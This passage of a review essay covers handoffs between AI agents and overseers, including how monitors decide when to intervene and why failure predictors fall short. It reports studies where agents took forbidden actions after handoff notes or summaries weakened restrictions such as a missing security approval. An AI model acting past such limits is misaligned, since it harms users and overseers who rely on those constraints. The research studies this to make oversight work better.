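Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. If the result is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses this one action, and then the small model resumes. Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 practice runs to set the threshold so that the large model would step in about five times per task.

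In ALFWorld, the small models matched the large ones when they got help on about 15% of steps, and did worse when they asked for help at random. The test cost $9.22 with Qwen3-80B alone, $15.39 with help from Qwen3-480B, and $52.44 with Qwen3-480B alone. Help didn't fully close the gap in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door. Qwen3-80B solved 85.5% of tasks alone and 95.0% with help from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 99.0%.

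The disagreement is probably due to the agents' differing strength. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the small models in ReDAct, solved 63.5% of the household tasks without help, while Lei and Huang's 9-billion-parameter model solved 17.5%. An agent that makes only occasional mistakes may need just an occasional good action from a stronger model, but an agent with a bad plan returns to it after each one. In one of Lei and Huang's runs, the small model had to put a clean ladle on a dining table. It picked up the ladle at its second action, then kept putting it down and picking it up again without washing it. The strong model took over after the ninth action and finished the task in six actions.

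ReDAct's requests for help in ALFWorld also came mostly late in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that in failing runs, the small model becomes less sure as it continues along a poor path. By then, a new plan may help more than a better next step. Lei and Huang tried a rule that used all their warning signs but handed over only one action at a time, and it solved just 87 tasks. That rule also spent less and scored actions differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of making the handoff permanent.

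Two other results limit the case for TACIT-Switch. On DABench, a set of data-analysis tasks, it solved 49 of 67 and the three methods compared with it solved 45 each, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the 274 household tasks, it processed fewer tokens than the restart rule, but 2.5% more when each token was weighted by the size of the model that processed it.

### Starting again from the original request

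A strong model that continues a weak model's work may also continue its mistakes. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by discarding the weak model's work before the strong model takes over. It applies to software repair, where the problem in a short bug report can result from either a typo or a fault that runs through several modules. The weak model first explores for a few turns, reading files and running tests. A small trained model then uses the record of that exploration to predict whether the weak model will succeed. If success looks likely, the weak model continues; otherwise, the strong model starts from the original request, without the record.

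Let r₁ be the predicted chance that the weak model succeeds, given its first K turns, and r₂ the strong model's chance, given the request alone. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of a full run by each, and c the cost of one weak turn. The weak model continues if

r₁ − λ(c₁ − Kc) ≥ r₂ − λc₂

where λ states how much success one would give up to save a dollar. The exploration has already cost Kc, so only the remainder of the weak model's run counts on the left. For example, suppose a weak run costs $0.10, of which three turns have used $0.03, a strong run costs $1.00 and succeeds 75% of the time, and λ is 0.2 per dollar. The right side is then 0.55, and the weak model continues if its own chance is at least 56.4%. In their experiments Son and colleagues simplify this to a single cut-off for r₁, which they tune on separate tasks.

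They tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with automatic tests, applying it after three exploratory turns. They scored the trade-off between cost and tasks solved on a scale where 0 means the router does no better than mixing the two models in proportion to their costs, and 1 means it solves as many tasks as the strong model at the weak model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the weak model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, the router scored 0.78, 0.15 more than the same router without the exploratory turns. At some settings it solved more tasks than the strong model alone, because the weak model can fix some bugs that the strong one cannot.

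Whether restarting beats continuing seems to depend on the task. Lei and Huang built a version of this router for ALFWorld and compared both approaches. With the same cut-off, restarting solved 115 tasks and continuing solved 106. After they retuned the cut-off for continuing, it solved 147, at slightly higher cost. It helps the second model if the first has already picked up a ladle the task needs, but program edits based on a wrong diagnosis may be worse than no edits.

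Restarting also requires restoring the original state. A software repository can be reset to its original files, but if an agent has sent an email or deleted a live database, the strong model has to start from the changed state.

### The price of an inherited history

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of what the receiving model should be given. It used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair handed over in both directions, at seven points based on how many steps the starting model took when it worked alone on tasks of similar difficulty. The earliest point was the step by which 5% of those solo runs had finished, and the latest was the step by which half had. The study comprised 58,000 runs, including the solo runs. The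 receiving model always got the original request and the files as the first model had left them. The history it got was either the complete record, a summary written by one of the two models, or nothing.

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the mean cost per task. The results for a model on its own differ between columns because each comparison includes only tasks that were still unfinished at the handoff.

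| What the receiver gets | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handoff, weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| No handoff, stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Files and full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Files and the first model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
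| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

Escalation with the full history was poor value. It closed less than half of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model in both pairs, and with Claude it cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start. Ganz and colleagues calculated from separate runs of the two models that abandoning Haiku's attempt and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and solved 79.2%. Much of the extra expense came from the length of the full history, which Opus had to process again at every step. Each step cost 2.2 times as much as it did when Opus worked from Haiku's summary.

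Removing the history improved escalation in both pairs, by 3 percentage points for Claude and 12 for GPT, so the weaker model's record seems to mislead the stronger one as well as burden it. Warning Opus that a different model had done the earlier work helped only slightly, raising its score from 69.3% to 70.5%.

Two differences may explain why TACIT-Switch succeeded despite also handing unfinished work to a stronger model. Its strong model received at most 4,000 characters of the ALFWorld history and none of the cheap model's private reasoning, so its handoff was closer to the trimmed versions. TACIT-Switch also chose when to hand off, whereas Ganz and colleagues fixed the handoff point in advance to study the transfer itself.

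Escalation closes more of the gap between the weaker and stronger models when the decisive information arrives late. Ganz and colleagues also used conversations in which a user reveals the requirements one at a time, so only the last model to act receives them all. In these conversations, escalation with the full history closed 86% of the gap between the Claude models. In a test of difficult web searches, it closed 96% of the gap between the GPT models but still cost more than starting again with the stronger model.

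### Passing work down to a cheaper model

In the opposite direction, the stronger model starts the task and a cheaper one finishes it. With the full history, Haiku's solve rate was 11 percentage points higher than when it worked alone, and each task cost ten cents more. Luna came within 5 points of Sol, but the handoff saved little money. Removing the history in this direction lowered the solve rate by 5 points in the Claude pair and 6 in the GPT pair. Without the history, both receivers took many more steps than they did with a summary, apparently because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had learned.

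Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, turned this direction into a practical method. They first looked at runs in which the cheap model failed after one handoff point but succeeded after the next, and asked what the strong model had done in between. In a task that involved fitting peaks in a spectrum, the strong model had worked out how to convert the horizontal axis. The cheap model fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates when it took over before that step, but finished correctly when it took over afterwards. Li and colleagues found three signs that work was ready to pass on: a substantial piece of it existed, running or inspecting it had given useful feedback, and what remained was narrow, such as a local repair or a final check. Even a failed test could be useful feedback if it narrowed down the problem.

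Asking the strong model itself to watch for these signs did not work well. Across 113 programming tasks, Kimi K3 never handed over and GLM-5.3 did so six times. GPT-5.6 Sol handed over every time, but the saving was modest. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate small model on 4,000 runs in which another AI system had marked the earliest suitable handoff. This small model checks the run after every turn, and the first time it outputs "ready", the cheap model takes over for the rest of the task.

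Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, this kind of handoff reduced the average bill by 65.9%. In 12 of the 22 combinations, accuracy improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 67.3% alone and 76.1% when it handed over to GPT-5.6 Luna, at 70.5% lower cost. When GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to Qwen 3.8 27B, a weaker model, the share of tasks solved fell from 68.1% to 60.2%. The savings with Qwen are also overstated, because Li and colleagues counted it as free on the grounds that it can run on a local machine, whereas they included the price of Luna.

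They also compared the single handoff with MTRouter, a method that chooses a model at every turn. With Kimi K3 and Qwen, the single handoff solved 72.6% of the programming tasks at $1.28 per task, while MTRouter solved 66.4% at $4.37. The single handoff did at least as well in the other three comparisons and cost less in each. An ideal switching rule would do at least as well as a single handoff, so these results are evidence about the switching rules that people can build at present.

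When an overseer permanently hands work down to a weaker model, the weaker model takes the last steps unsupervised. The programming tests score only the finished program, so they would miss most harm done along the way. The results also matter for intermittent control, because each cycle includes a handoff up to the overseer and another back down. If the pattern in *The Handoff Tax* holds there, the overseer should receive a short history when it takes over and leave a full one when it hands back.

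### What the receiver needs to know

The receiving model first needs to know the state of the work, which files alone convey badly. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had other models of roughly similar size continue. With only the files and the original request, a successor could not tell which tests had run, what had failed or why a line had changed. Adding the full record, a summary or a structured note reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%. The gains in tasks solved were smaller, and for two of the three successors the gains from notes were too small to rule out chance. The structured note had fixed fields, including changed files, test evidence, remaining uncertainty and the risk of undoing the changes. The opening prompt was about 10,000 characters long with the structured note, compared with 87,000 with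 the full record.

Restrictions are easier to lose than progress because they often aren't recorded in any file. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, a reviewer model finds that nobody has given the security approval needed to share a document. The handoff note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not cause a missed deadline. The next model acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the document.

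The reviewer spotted the obstacle in all 1,296 main runs. Notes that carried it over directly never weakened or lost it. After several rounds of summarising, 97% of the notes had weakened or lost it, and the next model chose a forbidden action in 32% of runs. Notes that left the approval for someone to sort out later weakened the obstacle less often, in 77% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in 61%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the instructions told the receiving model to trust the note and not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle.

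Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged notes by adding that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can authorise it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In the PocketOS case, such an entry might have been an instruction to the successor not to delete any storage volume, and to leave it alone until the founder had confirmed what it held. The order to stop mattered most. In a related test, it prevented every forbidden action by itself, while the rate was still 73.4% with only the missing condition.

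Requiring the receiving model to look for visible authorisation before acting also helped, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. The notes were as damaged as before, however, so another model that received the same note without the check could still take a forbidden action.

The same loss can occur without a change of model. When an agent's history grows too long, most coding tools replace it with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. The agent kept its progress because it could reread its own files. In records of real sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped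 descriptions of what to build.

A good summary of the work can therefore still omit the user's constraints. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes extracting these constraints and storing them separately from the summary. On its test, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary summaries kept only 17% of the constraints, while separate extraction preserved most. *Securing and Auditing* suggests that the loss comes from rewriting rather than shortening, because a tool that blanked out old outputs did as well on software repairs as one that summarised them. If so, a handoff should carry the constraints in their original words.

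How much of the earlier model's reasoning to pass on depends on which model receives it. A weaker successor benefits from the full record or a good summary of it. A stronger one does better with the files, the restrictions and a brief summary of the test results, and can consult the rest if needed. Li and colleagues tested this approach by putting the history in a log file that the receiver could search. When Qwen handed over to Kimi K3 three quarters of the way through its programming runs, Kimi solved 50.4% of the tasks with the log file and 37.2% with the whole history in its prompt, compared with 73.5% when it worked alone. Using the log file cost less than half as much as putting the whole history in the prompt.

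## Choosing the moment to intervene

Most systems decide when to call the overseer by predicting failure. A monitor estimates the chance that the agent will fail if it continues, and control passes to the overseer when the estimate crosses a threshold. The estimate may come from the agent's stated confidence, from the probabilities it gives to its own words, or from a separate model trained on past runs. ReDAct and SWE-Router both work roughly this way.

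For a single decision, the best possible rule can be to ask the overseer whenever the estimated risk of error exceeds a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, asking carries a loss of 0.1, and the overseer is always right. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Chow's rule, a theorem from 1970. The rule requires calibrated estimates, meaning that 30% of the answers with an estimated risk of 30% are wrong.

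The rule works in this example because help is worth the same in every case. In a long task, the value of help depends on what has already happened. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that has opened the wrong file with one that has emailed the wrong person. The two agents may be equally likely to fail, but an overseer can undo only the first agent's mistake.

### What help would change

A failure score describes what happens if the agent continues. To decide whether to step in, one also needs to know what happens if it doesn't. The difference is the intervention advantage:

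intervention advantage = expected result if the overseer intervenes now − expected result if the agent continues

Both results include everything that follows and the penalty for using the help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two states that have the same risk score, 0.82. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff carries a penalty of 0.05. In either state, letting the agent continue is worth 0.18 − 0.82, or −0.64.

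In state A, the agent is searching the wrong room, and a stronger model would finish the task 90% of the time. A handoff is worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the intervention advantage is 1.39. In state B, the agent has used most of its permitted steps, and the stronger model would succeed no more often than the agent. A handoff is worth −0.69, the intervention advantage is −0.05, and the best option is to quit. A rule based only on the score of 0.82 must treat both states the same way, so it either wastes a handoff in B or fails to hand off in A.

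TACIT-Switch only partly avoids this problem, because its fixed estimate of the strong model's chances cannot fall when the agent does something irreversible.

### Trying each option from the same point

Ordinary records are not enough to measure the intervention advantage, because each run shows the outcome of only one option. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed an agent's run to a chosen point, checked that the replay matched the original step by step, and tried each option from there: continuing to the end, handing over or quitting. The main experiments used two small language models in ALFWorld. The overseer was the simulation's built-in planner, which kept control after a handover until the task ended.

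A simple statistical model then learned to predict the results from 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence. This branching happens only during development, and in use the controller picks an option from the model's predictions without trying any out.

Zhang and colleagues measured each controller's regret, the result of the best option minus the result of the option it chose, averaged over the test points. In the key comparison, they changed only what the score was trained to predict and kept the features, the learning method and the way of setting thresholds the same. The last row of the table is an exception because it uses two predictions and needs a different rule to combine them. Regret can be compared only within a column.

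| What the controller learned to predict | Expert finishes the task | Expert acts for two steps | Expert acts for three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 | 0.232 | 0.347 |
| Result if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.365 | 0.366 |
| Success if the expert intervenes | 0.124 | 0.358 | 0.380 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 | 0.304 | 0.381 |
| Result if the expert intervenes | 0.094 | 0.316 | 0.434 |
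| Both results, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.106 | 0.214 |

With an expert who finishes the task, regret fell from 0.51 to 0.09 when the controller learned the result of intervening instead of the risk of failure. Regret also fell, from 0.30 to 0.10, in a second set of runs with test points spread over the whole task.

The intervention advantage, which is the difference between the expected results with and without help, was not the best training target because it doesn't indicate when to quit. An advantage of 0.1 might mean that help improves the expected result from 0.5 to 0.6, or only from −0.9 to −0.8. Predicting the two results separately avoids this problem.

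Recalibrating the failure score does not help decide when to intervene, because it changes the numbers but keeps their order. Two states that shared a score of 0.82 might now share a score of 0.70, and any threshold on the new score selects the same states as some threshold on the old one. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, the best option was to intervene in 46% and to quit in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed all along the scale. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's stated confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret of the resulting decisions stayed at 0.318.

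### A live test with a stronger model

In the live test, the controllers made their decisions as the agent worked on 300 new household tasks. The overseer, GPT-5.4, kept the task once it took over. Each task scored 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step.

| Rule | Handed off | Quit | Solved | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always continues | 0% | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
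| Always hand off | 100% | 0% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Hand off on predicted failure | 48% | 27% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on the results of each option | 35% | 28% | 45% | 0.020 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on the results of each option handed off less often than the failure rule and solved more tasks. It also solved more tasks than always handing off did, presumably because the small agent can finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 does not. Its mean score was higher than the failure rule's in all six groups of runs.

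The last row shows that quitting after one step scores almost as well as the best controller, because failure is penalized as much as success is rewarded and even GPT-5.4 failed most of the tasks. The test also didn't fix the number of handoffs or include a rule that could only continue or quit, so Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at the right time.

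### Help that lasts only a few steps

The right-hand columns of the first table come from variants in which the expert took two or three steps and then stopped. In these variants, predicting only the result of intervening was on average worse than predicting failure. Only the controller that predicted the results both with and without intervention still beat the failure score. An expert who finishes the task usually succeeds if anyone can, so a poor forecast for the expert is also a bad sign for the agent. That is not true when the expert stops after two steps, because the agent might have finished the task alone. Each variant had only six runs. The task also ended when the expert stopped, so these results do not show what happens when the agent gets control back.

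In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the overseer carried out the next three actions of a known solution and then handed control back to the agent. Training on the results of each option lowered regret from 0.245 to 0.169, a much smaller gain than with a permanent handoff in ALFWorld. The gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty for intervening from 0.05 to 0.20. When help is brief, the outcome depends heavily on what the agent does afterwards, which may be harder to predict.

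The better training target made little difference on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was a second attempt by the same model. The strong results therefore come mainly from one simulated household. The method also needs an environment that can return to the same point several times, so it can't be used on live systems. The extra runs roughly double the resources needed to collect data, although in a separate test with four options, a well-chosen quarter of them kept 92% of the benefit.

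### Accurate warnings that do harm

Interventions can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict failure from an agent's steps. On tasks it had not seen, the critic rated a failing case riskier than a successful one in 94% of comparisons. The program intervened when the critic put the chance of failure above 60%. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning, but no overseer took over the task.

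On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut one agent's success from 64% to 38%. A second agent stayed at 70%. Vasudev and colleagues explain such differences with three quantities:

- p is the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's successes that intervention turns into failures.

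The effect of switching the critic on is then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). This is the intervention advantage averaged over all tasks, with success as the only result that counts. The accuracy of the critic does not appear in it, except through its effect on r and d.

Developers can apply the formula to a small pilot before they deploy a critic. In a pilot of 50 household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time without help, and Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56%. At those rates, intervention should help an agent that fails more than 82% of the time, as this one did. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. An agent with the same r and d that failed half of its tasks would lose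 22 points.

Vasudev and colleagues tested the critic on HotPotQA at six thresholds, and it lowered the agent's success at all of them. The agent answered 57% of the questions correctly alone and 43% to 54% with the critic, depending on the threshold. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Undoing a step at that point often made the agent abandon the answer and begin an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions. A crude rule that allowed intervention only after step 5 reached 53%, almost as good as the critic's best threshold.

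Even if the critic had predicted failure perfectly and intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by only 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. These ceilings apply to two simple interventions, and a handoff to a capable overseer could have a higher recovery rate, which the pilot would have to measure separately. It is also unknown whether r and d measured on one kind of task carry over to another.

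In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show that the benefit of stopping a run early depends heavily on how the next attempt starts. Their monitor raised an alarm and stopped software repairs that seemed likely to fail, and the same model then started again without the earlier history. With a completely fresh start, the share of issues solved rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. With the same alarms, it reached 71.8% when the new attempt could inspect the abandoned edits and apply them if they looked useful. Wang and colleagues had set the monitor to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, so the second attempt had to make up for those too.

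### What failure scores detect

A high score can have three causes, and each calls for a different response. If the task is too hard for any available model, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. If only this attempt went wrong, the same model would probably succeed if it tried again. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) argues that current predictors for coding agents mostly detect the first two causes.

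Shi and Assunção tested predictors on 2,840 software-repair runs by seven models. After reading the first 20 steps, the predictors ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 63% of the time. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same issue did so 92% of the time. The record of the run added no measurable predictive power beyond the issue's difficulty and the model's identity. When a stronger model had failed an issue that a weaker one had solved, the predictors picked out the failed run only 42% of the time, worse than chance, apparently because they had learned to recognise the weaker models.

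Repeated runs of the same task make it clearer whether a monitor is detecting a failing run or only a difficult task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A score that labels the second task as risky ranks the 20 runs correctly in 90% of comparisons. Within either task it is no better than chance, because every attempt gets the same score. When only runs of the same task by the same agent were compared, early monitors were right in 50% to 55% of cases. Stopping runs early would save enough to be worthwhile only if monitors were right in about 84% to 93% of cases.

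These scores can still help to allocate work. SWE-Router's three exploratory turns may have been useful because they showed how hard the bug was, which helps in choosing between two models. But such scores give little reason to interrupt one attempt rather than another. In the software runs of Shi and Assunção, 45% of failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved, so handing over to another of them would not have helped. In a separate set of repeated runs, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model on the same issue. Better signals of a bad run would therefore be valuable if someone could find them early enough.

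### Deferring now or one step later

The alternative to intervening now is often to intervene a little later. Zhang and colleagues' replays leave this out, because in the "continue" option the agent worked alone to the end. They may therefore undervalue waiting. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, make the comparison directly. At each step their method, sequential learning to defer, compares two plans:

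- The expert acts now, at a cost of c, and the deferral rule decides who acts at each later step.
- The agent acts now, and the same rule decides who acts at each later step.

The two plans differ only in who takes the present step, but the first action can change everything afterwards. The method defers if

probability that (value of the expert acting now − c) exceeds (value of the agent acting now) > τ

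where τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. A lower cost c makes the method defer more readily, and Joshi and colleagues suggest a lower one for intensive care than for a chronic illness.

They give the example of a patient on pills whom a doctor would switch to an injection. Suppose the patient will recover with probability 0.9 if the switch happens today and 0.8 if it happens at the next visit, although the pills will seem to work well until then. A rule based only on the immediate result would not defer to the doctor today. The sequential method also considers the lower chance of recovery from waiting, and defers today if that loss outweighs the cost of the doctor's time. It can therefore call in the doctor before anything has visibly gone wrong.

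Different treatments can't be tested on the same patient from the same starting point, so the values come from records of past treatment. The method uses these records to estimate how patients respond to each action and how that response changes over time. Because the estimates are uncertain, it draws many plausible versions of the patient's future and works backwards through each from the last step. The probability in the formula is the share of these versions in which deferring now is better. If deferring now is better in 70 of 100 versions and τ is 0.6, the expert acts.

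On simulated and real medical data, the method balanced long-term outcomes against the number of deferrals better than rules based only on immediate results. It is a form of intermittent control, similar to the switching model of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues but without a switching cost. If a doctor had to study the patient's history at every call, the formula would overstate the appeal of frequent deferrals.

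### Asking for help too late

To call for help before making a mistake, an agent needs information that distinguishes a dangerous situation from a familiar one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that an agent's internal state may not contain this information. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to go right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and carried on.

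The agent could ask an expert program for its next action. In the first experiments, it asked when it was unsure what to do, according to one of five measures, such as a low probability for its preferred action. Help improved its results under all five measures. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and seldom when it came across the coin along the way. Asking at random times worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

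Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector of unfamiliar situations. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image, but even then it did only about as well as asking for help at random. To find out why, they trained two more rules for when to ask, using the test levels themselves. The rule given the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The rule given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since going right had always been enough.

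Later work suggests that the problem is common but not universal. When Danesh and colleagues trained coordination rules directly on the test tasks of YRC-Bench, rules that could see the raw surroundings beat those limited to the agent's internal information in 15 of 19 environments. Yet in 10 of the 19, simple measures of the agent's confidence did significantly better than the detector of unfamiliar situations, so watching the surroundings does not guarantee a good trigger. Among language-model agents, the early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found to be close to chance included probes of the model's hidden states. The signal grew stronger later in the run, when an intervention could save less.

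The theoretical paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) analyzes a better trigger, in which the agent asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too far from anything it has experienced. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time, even when some errors cannot be undone. This guarantee depends on a distance measure under which nearby situations call for similar actions. In CoinRun, a distance computed from the agent's internal state would have treated a level with the coin in the middle as familiar.

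## Handing the wheel back to a driver

When an automated car signals too late that its driver must take over, the driver has only a few seconds to put down a phone, work out what is happening and steer. The car is the agent here and the driver is its overseer. More than a hundred experiments have measured how quickly drivers respond, and fewer have measured how well they drive afterwards.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. The United Nations rules for driver assistance systems leave responsibility with the driver. At Level 3 the driver may look away and read, but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. At Level 4 the car must reach safety by itself, so it can run with nobody at the wheel, perhaps with advice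 from remote staff. Level 3 is usually a form of intermittent control, because the driver can switch the automation on again once conditions allow.

### From the request to stable driving

The table gives average times from simulator experiments in which drivers had a time budget of seven seconds. The distances assume a speed of 120 km/h.

| Moment | Seconds after the request | Distance travelled |
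|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.9 | 30 m |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.8 | 60 m |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.9 | 97 m |
| Collision if nobody acts | 7.0 | 233 m |

The driver also has to understand the scene, ideally before the first action, but no sensor records when that happens, so experimenters look for indirect signs such as a glance in the mirror or over the shoulder. Driving becomes stable much later than any event in the table, often more than half a minute after the request.

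Takeover time usually means the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. Many researchers count an action as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Takeover quality is how well the driver then drives, for example how hard they brake and whether they check the next lane before moving into it.

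A person can take over very quickly and still fail. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes the crash of Comair flight 3272 in January 1997. Ice built up on the wings as the plane descended towards Detroit, and the plane began to roll to the left. The autopilot turned the controls to the right to compensate, which masked the problem. No alarm sounded when the roll passed 25 degrees, the most the autopilot could command. At 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected, and in less than two seconds the roll reached 140 degrees. The pilots turned the controls in the correct direction within one second of the disconnection but could not save the plane.

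### Faster reactions, rougher driving

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. Their 32 participants, all BMW employees, sat in a motion simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and did not need watching, and gave them a task that required looking at a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash in their lane, and a tone and an icon told them to take over. They could stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty. Another 13 people came upon the same crash while driving manually, with no warning.

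When drivers had 5 seconds to take over, they first braked after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered after 2.3. When they had 7 seconds, they first braked after 3.1 and first steered after 3.7. They therefore used the extra two seconds partly to decide what to do and partly to make a longer manoeuvre.

Both groups drove much more roughly than people who had been driving all along. The strongest acceleration, including braking and sideways forces, averaged 6.8 m/s² with the 5-second budget, against 2.9 for manual drivers given the same time. With 7 seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Three drivers in the 5-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second crash.

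Many later experiments adopted 7 seconds as their standard time budget, but the original result only weakly supports treating it as safe. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers performed worse after automation even with 7 seconds, and they had usable data from only 13 drivers in that group. Their sample was also too small to show a clear difference in manoeuvre strength between 5 and 7 seconds.

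### The first forty seconds of manual driving

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured how long drivers needed to steer steadily again after automation switched off. It had usable results from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway with gentle curves and a 70 mph speed limit. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. Each time, the driver steered by hand for about a minute before the automation came back on.

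In both drives, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume real control. They then made a burst of steering corrections, and the car's position in its lane settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, their gaze was erratic for up to 40 seconds. Drivers watched the road more steadily when it switched off at regular intervals, and they made more of the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane.

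The first part of this delay may look worse than it was, because the automation gave no advance warning and a car that starts in the centre of a nearly straight lane needs little steering for a while. Neither fact explains the unsteady driving afterwards. The cold start, which was a single bad step in the worked example, can therefore last much longer than the takeover itself. If a second hazard appears 20 seconds after the first, the driver may still be driving worse than usual.

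Regular practice seems to help, but Merat and colleagues do not consider it practical to switch the automation off every six minutes, and few people would buy a car that did so. The other trigger had a useful side effect, as around half of the drivers had learned by the third switch-off to keep the automation running by watching the road. Having to watch the road defeats the purpose of Level 3, where the driver may look away, but this trigger could suit a Level 2 car.

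### Taking over without a deadline

Many takeovers will be routine, for instance when a car approaches its motorway exit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph on a motorway with moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to resume control or give it back to the car, and they were to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one drive they had nothing else to do, and in another they read *National Geographic* while the car drove.

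| Transfer | Median time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Car to driver, no other task | 4.6 s | 2.0–25.8 s |
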